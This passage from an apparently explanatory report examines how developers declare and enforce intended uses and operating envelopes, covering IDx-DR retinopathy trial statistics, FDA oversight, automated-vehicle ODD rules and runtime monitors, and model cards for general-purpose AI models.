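The paper reports that the system exceeded its 85% target for sensitivity. The estimate was 87.2%, but its confidence interval extended below 85%. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. A clinic can conclude that the software finds more than three-quarters of cases, and probably more than 80%, but not that its true sensitivity is above 85%.

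The headline figures also leave out 33 people whose photographs the software rejected, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic sends these patients home, it finds 173 of the 208 cases, or 83%. If it refers them to a specialist, as the maker's warnings advise after a failed test, it finds 183, or 88%. How staff handle a failed test therefore matters as much to patients as a modest change in the algorithm.

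The participants whose results could not be analysed differed from the rest. Among them, 48% had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of those analysed. People with cataracts fall within the indications, so a clinic with many elderly patients should expect a higher rate of failed tests than the trial's average. Black participants made up 47% of the unanalysable group and 28% of the analysed group. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but an assessor should ask about a gap of that size.

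### How little a small subgroup shows

The indication "adults diagnosed with diabetes" includes people of every ethnicity and with either main type of diabetes. The strength of the evidence for each group depends on how many people in it had retinopathy, because only their results can show whether the software misses cases.

Suppose a trial includes 20 such people from one group and the software finds 18. The sensitivity in that group looks like 90%. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value $p$ at which 18 or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance:

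$$\sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.68.$$

The same reasoning puts the upper end of the interval at about 99%. The software might therefore miss anywhere from almost none to almost a third of the cases in this group. If it found 180 out of 200 cases, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%. But if 24% of patients have the disease, including 200 cases means enrolling more than 800 people from that group, about as many as in the whole IDx-DR trial.

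In the trial, retinal scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, and the software gave a positive result for 16 of them (84%, with an interval from 60% to 97%). Other groups were smaller. About 7% of the 819 participants, or roughly 58 people, had type 1 diabetes. If retinopathy was as common among them as among the others, about 14 had it. Only 12 participants were Asian, so the trial probably included about three Asian patients with the disease.

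Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. This is weak reassurance, because the software missed only 25 cases, too few to rule out a large difference between groups. They also argue that the bleeding and other lesions the software detects look the same in all ethnic groups. That supports a broad indication, but it does not address differences in how easily staff can photograph an eye.

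Restricting the indications for IDx-DR to groups with a few hundred cases each would probably do more harm than good. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations they should, and the paper cites studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. Patients excluded from the software would often get a worse test or none. It would be better for the regulator to keep the broad indication and require the label to show the number of cases in each group, so that a clinic serving mostly Asian patients knows how little evidence there is for them. A broad indication is harder to defend where patients already have a good alternative.

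### The same accuracy in another population

Even a perfectly stable accuracy does not fix what a positive result means. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $\pi$ of patients who have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

This quantity is the positive predictive value (PPV). The table applies a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% to 10,000 people in two clinics. In one, 24% of patients have the disease, as in the trial. In the other, which might see mostly people with recently diagnosed diabetes, 5% do.

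| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,400 | 500 |
| Correct positive results | 2,088 | 435 |
| False positive results | 684 | 855 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 75% | 34% |
| Cases missed | 312 | 65 |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 96% | 99% |

A positive result is correct three times out of four in one clinic and one time out of three in the other. Both clinics are within the indications, which do not specify how common the disease should be. The 73% that the FDA reported for IDx-DR therefore depends on how common the disease was among the trial's participants as well as on the software.

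The disease was more common among those participants than among ordinary patients, because partway through the study the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 500 analysed participants recruited without this selection, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 70% of positive results would be correct.

For retinopathy, a false positive leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway, and the FDA considered this a minor risk. That judgement would be different if a positive result led straight to surgery. Specialists would still notice the difference between the clinics, since two-thirds of the patients referred by the second clinic would not have the condition.

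In practice the accuracy may change as well. Specificity in the trial was higher in people over 65, probably because younger retinas reflect more light and the software can mistake the reflections for lesions. A clinic with young patients could have less disease and a higher rate of false alarms.

### A different camera

The declared patients and camera have not changed since 2018, but the software has. The FDA cleared an updated version in June 2021 based on the original trial and a new usability study, according to Innolitics. A later version replaced the program that judges image quality. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the maker ran this version on images from 850 participants in the 2017 trial. Sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher than before, but the share of people who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. The FDA cleared this version in June 2022.

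Stored images suit that kind of comparison because both versions can be tested on images from the same patients. They cannot show how staff react to the new program's feedback, which affects whether staff take another photograph. The images also become a weaker test with each reuse, because developers learn which cases their software gets wrong.

When the researchers changed the camera, they needed to test the software on new patients. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested the company's software, adapted for a cheaper handheld camera, on 626 people at eight clinics. Sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%. The handheld camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view. Of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, the software missed 14, mostly because the damage lay outside the picture.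 Expert readers who saw only the handheld images missed the same 14 and nine more.

The researchers argue that the cheaper handheld version could still find more disease overall. It would have to reach only 7% more patients to find as many cases as the original (87.2 / 81.5 = 1.07). This is a fair argument for poor clinics that would otherwise have no test, but it leaves out false alarms. If 5% of patients had the disease, about one in five positive results from the handheld version would be correct, compared with one in three for the original.

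The trial also shows how much a sensitivity figure depends on the reference standard. The same software answers had a per-eye sensitivity of 97.3% when the experts graded the handheld images the software had used, and 79.6% when the experts had the wider photographs and the scan. An assessor comparing two devices with the same indications should check which reference standard each maker used.

The maker's current indications still list only the NW400. Competitors have declared more cameras. The FDA cleared AEYE-DS for the NW400 and the handheld Optomed Aurora, while EyeArt's indications, on another FDA form, list three cameras. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total.

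### Evidence across the FDA's list

Few AI devices have a trial like IDx-DR's in the public record. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients before testing them. Twelve had posted results and twelve had peer-reviewed publications. Three had been studied for patient outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

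The populations in these studies were often narrower than the indications. Most (62%) were observational studies with small, uniform groups of patients. Few analysed subgroups, and many left out vulnerable people. Lunde attributes this partly to the 510(k) route, because a maker that can cite an older device has little reason to pay for a trial at several hospitals.

These counts measure public evidence, and the FDA's files may contain more. A maker can test a scan-reading program on stored images from many hospitals without registering a trial. Not every device needs a study of patient outcomes, either. Doctors already know that early treatment of retinopathy saves sight, so a trial of accuracy is enough to show that IDx-DR is useful. Accuracy is weaker evidence of usefulness when a program detects a condition for which early treatment has no proven benefit.

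Even with Lunde's figures, a hospital usually cannot tell from published studies whether a program worked on patients like its own at a site that had no part in developing it. The hospital should ask the maker for the number of test sites, the ages of the patients, the scanners used and the number of disease cases in each group, and compare each with the indications for use.

Reports of harm after sale do not fill this gap, because an absence of reports is poor evidence that a device works across its indications. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for retinopathy software lists one adverse-event report, from 2025, for all manufacturers. It concerned glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye, which IDx-DR's warnings exclude. A missed case of retinopathy may never come to light, or may do so only years later, when people may not connect it with the test.

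### Changes agreed in advance

A maker that improves its software normally has to apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This can take months. For example, the maker of IDx-DR dated its application for the 2022 update September 2021, and the FDA cleared the update nine months later.

A maker can avoid the second application with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the maker will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If a later change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the maker can release the change without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service notes that a plan can also include performance requirements and a requirement to notify users. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, and makers now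 include them in ordinary clearances. *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes one such clearance, for a platform on which pathologists read digital slides.

For a retinopathy test, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the algorithm on more photographs or to speed it up. The plan would name the test images, the reference standard and the results the new version must reach. If the new version failed, the maker would have to keep the old one or apply to the FDA.

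The changes must normally stay within the intended use, because that is the use the FDA judged. Suppose the maker of IDx-DR wanted it to detect glaucoma too. In the 2017 trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 6 of them received a negative result. The software could pass every retinopathy test in its plan and still miss most glaucoma. The plan would test it on the wrong patients, against the wrong reference standard, and would not estimate the harm from a missed case. A new camera is harder to classify. The purpose would be the same, but IDx-DR's indications name the camera, and the handheld trial shows that accuracy can depend heavily on it.

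Plans also need to prevent small losses in performance from adding up. Suppose a plan accepts any update whose sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates could each pass and together reduce sensitivity from 87% to 77%. The plan should compare every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed, and periodically test on data from new patients.

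### Generative devices

IDx-DR can produce three outputs (retinopathy detected, retinopathy not detected, or images not good enough), so a trial can summarise its performance in a few percentages. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive any question and give different answers to the same one. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warned that uncertainty about the limits of such a device's output can make it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use. Without those, the FDA has trouble deciding how risky the device is and which rules apply.

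As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the FDA had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to RecovryAI's generative application for patients.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate these devices and took comments until 19 October. The FDA proposes to rate their risk on two axes and to replace part of the usual evidence with a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training and examination of doctors. The device would first undergo benchmark tests without patients, and a clinical study would then confirm the results. The FDA also asked how closely makers should monitor devices after sale, and how to handle agents and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. According to *FDA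 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in fiscal year 2027.

An examination tests a doctor on a small part of medicine, and examiners infer that a candidate who does well knows most of the rest. This inference is less secure for a model, which may have seen the benchmark questions in training or may fail when a patient words a question badly. The clinical study therefore matters more than the word "confirmation" suggests, and it should use the patients and kinds of question that the maker declares.

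Benchmarks that count errors per answer can also understate the risk to a patient. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 2% of questions and a patient asks 20. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. A maker should declare how long a conversation its device is fit for and test the device in conversations of that length.

A medical AI is much easier to test when its output is narrow, even if the underlying model is broad. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for a program built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The program marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. An assessor can count how many abnormalities it finds and misses, as with any older program of that type, whatever else the foundation model could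 do.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a different way to build up evidence, using real patients and loosening supervision in stages. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Physicians review decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample.

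Learning on patients is reasonable because the narrow scope limits the harm that a wrong decision can do. These sample sizes give only moderate assurance. By the formula used earlier for test drives, 100 prescriptions without a serious error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 lower that bound to 0.6%. If ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin and all ten decisions were good, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%.

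The weekly sample is also slow to reveal serious errors. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 0.6% were seriously wrong, they would need about six months to have a 95% chance of seeing one. That delay may be acceptable for a skin cream. A state that wanted to apply the same stages to blood thinners would need far more patients at each stage, and should base the move to lighter supervision on the errors found as well as the number of patients treated.

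## Keeping a system inside its envelope while it runs

Test results apply only while the declared conditions hold, and conditions change during use. Fog can form on a route that was clear when the vehicle set out, or a clinic can photograph a patient who is too young for the software. The declaration then protects people only if someone or something notices the change and responds.

### Who does the checking

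A developer can have the system check a condition, leave the check to the operator, or tell the user to do it. The campus shuttle described earlier uses the first two methods. Its sensor measures the light, and staff look for snow and ice before each shift.

A sensor can take a reading many times a second, but an inspection at six in the morning cannot detect ice that forms at nine in the evening. Limits that depend on inspection therefore need inspections frequent enough to catch the hazard. Instructions to users are the weakest check because the user has to know the limit, remember it and be willing to stop, and crashes involving driver-assistance systems show that users often fail to do this. Medical devices still depend heavily on instructions because many of their limits concern a patient's history.

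The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles relies on both the system and the operator to keep a vehicle inside its envelope. The manufacturer must write an operating manual that sets out operational restrictions, environmental conditions (the regulation's example is "no snow") and any staff the service needs. The manual is annexed to the approval certificate and must be available to the company running the vehicles.

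The manufacturer cannot leave everything to the manual, because Annex II, point 3 requires the driving system itself to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD). That point's list of conditions includes rain, fog and lane markings but is not exhaustive, so a manufacturer that wants staff to check for unlisted conditions, such as ice on the ground or crowds, should get the authority's agreement first.

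### The EU's boundary duties

The requirements in point 3 follow the order of a journey. Before setting off, the system must be able to "determine" whether the activation conditions are met. The text does not expressly forbid activation when they are not, but it requires the system to respond whenever a condition is "not fulfilled", and the obvious response in a parked vehicle is to stay parked. The European Commission's 2026 amendment on automated valet parking is more explicit. The feature must check all activation conditions against its ODD. If the ODD excludes occupants, the feature may operate only when no person or animal is in the car.

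On the road, the system must detect when a condition stops holding and anticipate exits from the ODD. The invented lorry, for example, drives itself along a motorway between two depots. At 80 km/h, braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 62 m and less than six seconds to stop, but stopping there would leave it in a live lane. If the next lay-by is 2 km away, the lorry needs 90 seconds' notice. Its cameras cannot measure fog that far ahead, so the warning has to come from a weather station, a forecast or another vehicle.

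When the vehicle reaches the boundary, the system must warn the operator, if there is one, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. It must signal its intention to passengers and other road users. The vehicle may move off again only after an operator or the system's own checks have confirmed that the cause is gone.

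The regulation also requires the system to record certain events, including the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the resulting stop, with the time, position and, where appropriate, the reason. Leaving the ODD is not itself a listed event, so if fog closes in and the system fails to detect it, the logs show nothing unusual. To find these missed exits, an authority has to compare the vehicle's journeys with independent sources, such as weather records or the city's list of roadworks.

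Point 3 sets no maximum rate for missed exits or needless stops. California's rule, as written, allows no exceptions, since the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles are incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits as inevitable on open roads. Its example safety argument, for automated lorries running between depots, therefore claims separately that the system reads each condition correctly, recognises when the readings amount to an exit, and stops in response. An assessor should ask for evidence on each claim, because the errors add up. If the three steps are equally reliable and fail independently, each has to work 98.3% of the time for the system to handle 95% of exits.

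### The UN guidance on operation outside the ODD

The UN rules of June 2026 leave more to interpretation, and a separate guidance document explains them without adding obligations. Negotiators disagreed about the guidance on operating outside the ODD but reached a compromise in papers for their July 2026 session, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

The compromise refers to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", in line with the UN definition, which gives each feature its own ODD. A parking feature that switches on at a motorway exit is outside its ODD, even if the car has another feature designed for that road. The compromise also replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which fits better when fog forms around a moving car, because nobody has broken a rule. The new phrase also makes it easier to report such an event without admitting fault.

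The UN rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, from those that do not. An earlier draft suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard when stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed a correction in April 2026 that would require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD.

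A fallback user can help only if there is time to take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council therefore proposed in September that the vehicle stop itself when there is too little time for a safe handover. China's new standard already requires a minimal risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Other questions remain open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the July text on failed stops dropped its provisions on where the vehicle stops. The negotiators postponed the case of a vehicle that stops as designed but in a place that contributes to a collision. That omission is serious because a stop in a blind bend could count as a success. A British paper from September sets out three options for what a feature without a fallback user should record after an ODD exit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation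 document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance, so manufacturers preparing applications now are working from a draft.

### Geofences

A geofence keeps a vehicle within a set of places by comparing its position with a map. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format, developed by an industry body, in which a server gathers information about roads, weather and closures and marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited for a given driving system. The mark can depend on the hour or the day of the week. The vehicle must not activate the system on a prohibited road or lane, and it still has to check the conditions with its own sensors on an allowed one.

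The server can use information that a vehicle lacks on its own, such as a closure another car reported ten minutes earlier. But the server's data can be out of date. If a road crew puts out cones at nine and the notice reaches the server at noon, the server treats the closed lane as allowed for three hours. Waymo's cars were inside their mapped area when they drove into the closure on US Route 101.

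A position error of five metres can make a system mistake a motorway for the service road beside it, where the rules differ. Under the EU's valet parking amendment, a car that only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a temporary location error, may continue without stopping if the system then confirms that it is still inside. The amendment sets no limit on how long the doubt may last. At the maximum speed of 30 km/h, a car covers 25 m in three seconds, enough to take it down a ramp in a car park. A manufacturer should set its own limit and have the car slow down while its position is uncertain.

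The developer also has to decide what happens when the connection drops. Treating a missing answer as "prohibited" is safer, but then any tunnel without a signal can cause a stop.

### Measuring the conditions directly

Sensors on the vehicle can measure rain, light and lane markings, but the measurement often differs slightly from the condition that matters. A rain sensor on a windscreen reacts to spray from a lorry on a dry day, and reads zero after a storm even when there is still deep water on the road. If a camera finds no lane markings, the paint may have worn away or the lens may be dirty. The camera can also mistake a line of tar for a marking and report no problem.

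A second, independent source can reduce some of these errors. The shuttle could check its light sensor's reading against the time of sunset, and its cameras' view of the lane against a map. Two cameras of the same model are less useful, because low sun can blind both at once.

Even accurate readings cause problems when they are close to a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a system that is outside its ODD when the delay on its data link exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that figure, the system can cross the boundary many times without anyone noticing. While outside its ODD, it might still be able to drive but not to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, so if a fault occurred then, stopping safely could depend on luck.

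The usual remedy is to set two thresholds. The shuttle, which may not operate in rain of 2.5 mm/h or more, could stop at 2.2 mm/h and start again only after ten minutes below 1.8 mm/h. Stopping at 2.2 mm/h also leaves a margin for errors in the gauge. However, the shuttle will sometimes stand still in rain that its declaration allows.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can build a sensor for every condition that might confuse a trained model. Developers therefore also use out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained. In one common method, the model turns each image into a list of numbers $z$ that describes its features. The developer records the average $\mu$ of these lists over the training images and their covariance $\Sigma$, which captures how the features vary together. The monitor then computes how far a new image lies from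 the average:

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu).$$

If $d$ exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. The developer might choose the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it. That choice sets the false-alarm rate for ordinary images, but not the share of problem images that the monitor will catch. That share depends on which problems occur, and the developer can measure it only for the kinds it thought to collect. For example, a detection rate from a test on snow and fog is weak evidence of how well the monitor will detect smoke.

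A low false-alarm rate per image can still mean many false alarms per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour. The developer can require ten unfamiliar images in a row before the vehicle reacts. This removes many brief errors, but not those with a lasting cause, which persist because consecutive images are nearly identical. It also delays the reaction by about a second, during which the lorry travels 22 m at 80 km/h. Anyone who compares two monitors should ask for results per hour of driving.

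### Unfamiliar is not the same as undeclared

An input can be unlike the training data but inside the declared envelope, or the reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes inputs outside the ODD from parts of the ODD that the model does not adequately cover, either because the data were hard to collect or because the model could not be built to handle those parts. Its example of an input outside the ODD is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe. The table adds invented cases for the same car, which its maker has declared for roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h.

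| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the declaration | An ordinary stop sign in daylight | A European sign half covered with stickers |
| Outside the declaration | A road that looks like the others but has a limit of 70 km/h | A Chinese sign |

An unfamiliar-input detector should react to both cases in the right-hand column. It will miss the road with the higher limit because nothing in the image is unusual. A map would show that limit but not the stickers. A developer therefore needs more than one kind of monitor to prove that the vehicle stays within its ODD.

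A car that meets the sign with stickers is still inside its declared conditions, so the certificate applies and the maker has claimed that the car can handle them. If the monitor stops the car there, it may have prevented an accident, but it has also exposed a gap between the declared envelope and the tested one. The maker should collect such cases and either retrain the model or narrow the declaration.

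The two boundaries are hard to align. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, in its work on landing aircraft by camera, that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. Some monitors check the state and surroundings of the aircraft or vehicle against the design requirements, while others check the ranges and distributions of the data. If a drop of water on the lens blurred the runway during an approach within the declared daylight and visibility limits, the first kind of monitor would report no problem.

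### What a good monitor still gets wrong

Suppose a fleet runs for 10,000 hours and conditions are outside the ODD for 2% of that time. The monitor detects 95% of those hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. For simplicity, each hour is either entirely inside or entirely outside the ODD, and every alarm leads to one stop.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 190 | 10 | 200 |
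| Inside the ODD | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The monitor misses 10 of the hours the vehicle spends outside its operational design domain (ODD) and stops the vehicle needlessly in 98 of the hours it spends inside. About a third of all stops are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1%, because the vehicle spends much more time inside its ODD than outside.

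Better planning raises the proportion of false alarms. If the operator checks the forecast and keeps the vehicles in the depot on bad days, the time outside the envelope might fall to 0.1%, or 10 hours. The monitor would then miss only half an hour, but about 91% of its alarms would be false. Staff who find nothing wrong in nine alarms out of ten may start to dismiss them all, including the real one. Misuse filters on language models have the same problem, because most requests are harmless.

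### The risk of stopping

A stopped vehicle can be hit from behind, block an ambulance or leave passengers beside fast traffic. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affected how safe the outcome was after a fault. Canada's proposed clarification of the UN rules lists a lane, a shoulder and a parking spot as possible resting positions, which are not equally dangerous.

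A simple model shows when a stricter monitor is worth having. Let $h$ be the expected harm from an hour of driving outside the ODD and $s$ the expected harm from one stop. The monitor in the table leaves a total harm of $10h + 288s$. A looser one that catches 80% of the hours outside and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of the rest leaves about $40h + 170s$. The stricter monitor is safer if

$$118\,s < 30\,h, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s < \tfrac{1}{4}h \text{ approximately.}$$

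The campus shuttle can pull over at walking pace, so a stop probably does little harm and the stricter monitor is the better choice. For a lorry on a motorway without a shoulder, the looser one may be safer. A manufacturer that loosens its monitor is therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith. But needless stops also cost it money in lost fares, recovery crews and complaints, which gives it a reason to loosen the monitor whether or not doing so makes anyone safer. An authority should ask for the estimates of $h$ and $s$ behind the chosen threshold, with commercial costs left out.

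The manufacturer can also reduce the number of stops by widening the declaration. Suppose half of the 200 hours outside the ODD were in rain just above the limit, and the manufacturer raises the limit to include them. With the same monitor performance, the stops fall from 288 to 194 and the missed hours from 10 to 5. Both figures improve even though the vehicle drives no better, and it now spends about 94 more hours driving in heavier rain. The change is justified only if tests show that the vehicle can handle that rain. An authority that tracks ODD exits over time should therefore recalculate the old figures whenever the declaration changes.

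A graded response eases some of this pressure. The EU regulation's definition of a control strategy includes temporary restrictions such as a lower speed, and the shuttle already slows to 15 km/h when rain reaches 1 mm/h. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* argues against treating a vehicle as either operational or non-operational after a fault, and cites a 2025 demonstration by Aniculăesei and colleagues of controlled degradation and handover at the system's limits. But reduced operation needs its own evidence. Slowing down helps with braking on a wet road, but a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian in fog may still fail at 15 km/h. Point 3 still requires a stop at the envelope's boundary.

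### Input gates in medical devices

A medical program can refuse an input before giving a result. For IDx-DR, the retinopathy test described in the previous section, the developer could enforce some limits in software, but others depend on what staff ask and what patients remember.

| Declared limit | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usable photographs | Software that judges image quality | Disease outside the area photographed |
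| Topcon NW400 camera | Accepting only files labelled with that model | A dirty lens or a wrong label |
| Aged 22 or over | Comparing the date of birth with today's date | A date entered wrongly |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | A question to the patient, or a search of the records | A diagnosis at another clinic |
| No blurred vision or floaters | A question to the patient | Symptoms the patient does not mention |

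The quality gate is the closest equivalent to a driving monitor, and it has the same trade-off. When the maker replaced IDx-DR's gate, accuracy rose slightly but fewer people received a result. In a programme testing 10,000 people, 120 more patients would go without a result.

Patients whose photographs the software rejects may be more likely to have the disease. In the 2017 trial, 30% of them had it, compared with 24% of the others, although the numbers are too small to establish a difference. Rejecting a photograph is safe only if the clinic refers the patient to a specialist and the patient goes. If only half of the rejected patients with the disease went, the clinic would find 86% of all cases, compared with 88% if they all went.

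A sharp picture can also pass the gate and still be inadequate, as happened in the handheld trial when damage lay outside the frame. A program that checks only focus and brightness will not reject such an image. Only a wider photograph or a second kind of examination would reveal the damage.

Age checks raise a legal difficulty that driving limits do not. A US doctor may lawfully use the test off label on a 20-year-old with diabetes, and software that refuses every patient under 22 removes that choice. Such a refusal also gives staff a motive to enter a false date of birth in the patient's record. The software could instead show a warning and let the doctor continue after entering a reason. This would stop fewer unsuitable tests, but it would accurately record how often clinics use the device off label.

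## Intended-use statements for general-purpose models

A retinopathy test can check whether a patient is within the age limit its maker declared. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks and be part of many products, and their developers rarely have such a limit to enforce. A developer may name a few intended uses, such as coding or research, but people can ask the model for anything. Developers usually publish their intended-use statements in a model card, a format that researchers designed for models with a single task.

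### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- or two-page record called a model card. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

Under intended use, the developer lists the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses. In the out-of-scope entry, the developer warns against uses that people might easily mistake for intended ones. One sample limit is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which anyone can check by counting the tokens (words or parts of words).

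The factors section of a model card resembles the list of attributes in an operational design domain (ODD). The developer names the groups of people, the instruments and the surroundings that may affect performance, such as skin type, camera and lighting. If the developer did not test a relevant factor, they should explain why in the card.

One of the paper's two worked examples is a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photos in an album, mainly for younger audiences. The card lists emotion detection as out of scope, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face looked as if it was smiling. The test results support the focus on younger audiences, because when the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often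 for older men than for other groups. An assessor can therefore trace both limits to evidence. The card also lists the lack of race and skin type labels in the test photographs as a gap.

The other example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its developer does not intend it for fully automated moderation or for judging individuals. These limits concern how a customer uses the score, which the developer cannot tell from the comment. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new model card with every release.

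Under the proposal, developers may define intended uses as broadly as they like. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as its author, and they also recommend outside audits.

### What developers put in their cards

Many developers share models on Hugging Face, where each model's page can display a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Developers had written cards for 32,111 of them (43%), and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows the share of cards with content in each section.

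| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model than to state its limits. Among the model cards with a section on uses, 58% explained what the model was for, but only 8% named improper or out-of-scope uses. The share naming such uses was 45% for the 100 most downloaded models. Most developers therefore wrote permissive declarations, probably unintentionally.

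For an experiment, one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for a batch of 16 models but did not clearly change for the other 26, so it is uncertain whether a better card attracts users. Although writing a card takes little time, users in an earlier study by Hugging Face found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write.

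In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), a language model wrote model cards for 48 models from their files and research papers. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. A program can work out from a paper what a model does, but only the developer can decide which uses it is willing to take responsibility for, so anyone else who writes the intended-use section is guessing what the developer intends.

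Toma and colleagues found model cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face, but only 231 of the 926 English cards had at least 1,000 words of description. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. These figures are higher than those from 2022, but the increase does not prove that cards have improved, because the samples are small and Mamirov and colleagues counted even superficial mentions.

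The same 100 cards put information about usage under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for software to find. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a standard tool to turn the public information on 97,940 models into machine-readable records. The records contained technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and an intended use for none. The zero must partly reflect the tool's limits, since many popular cards do state intended uses. Still, a company that screened models with those records would find no declared use for any of them. Nearly every record also had a description, but only 0.2% of the descriptions were more than placeholder text, so a regulator should not treat a filled field as a declaration.

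### Who checks the statements that rules require

Several rules now ask for intended-use statements, and in most cases nobody has to verify them before people start using the model.

| Rule | What the developer states | Who gets the statement | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
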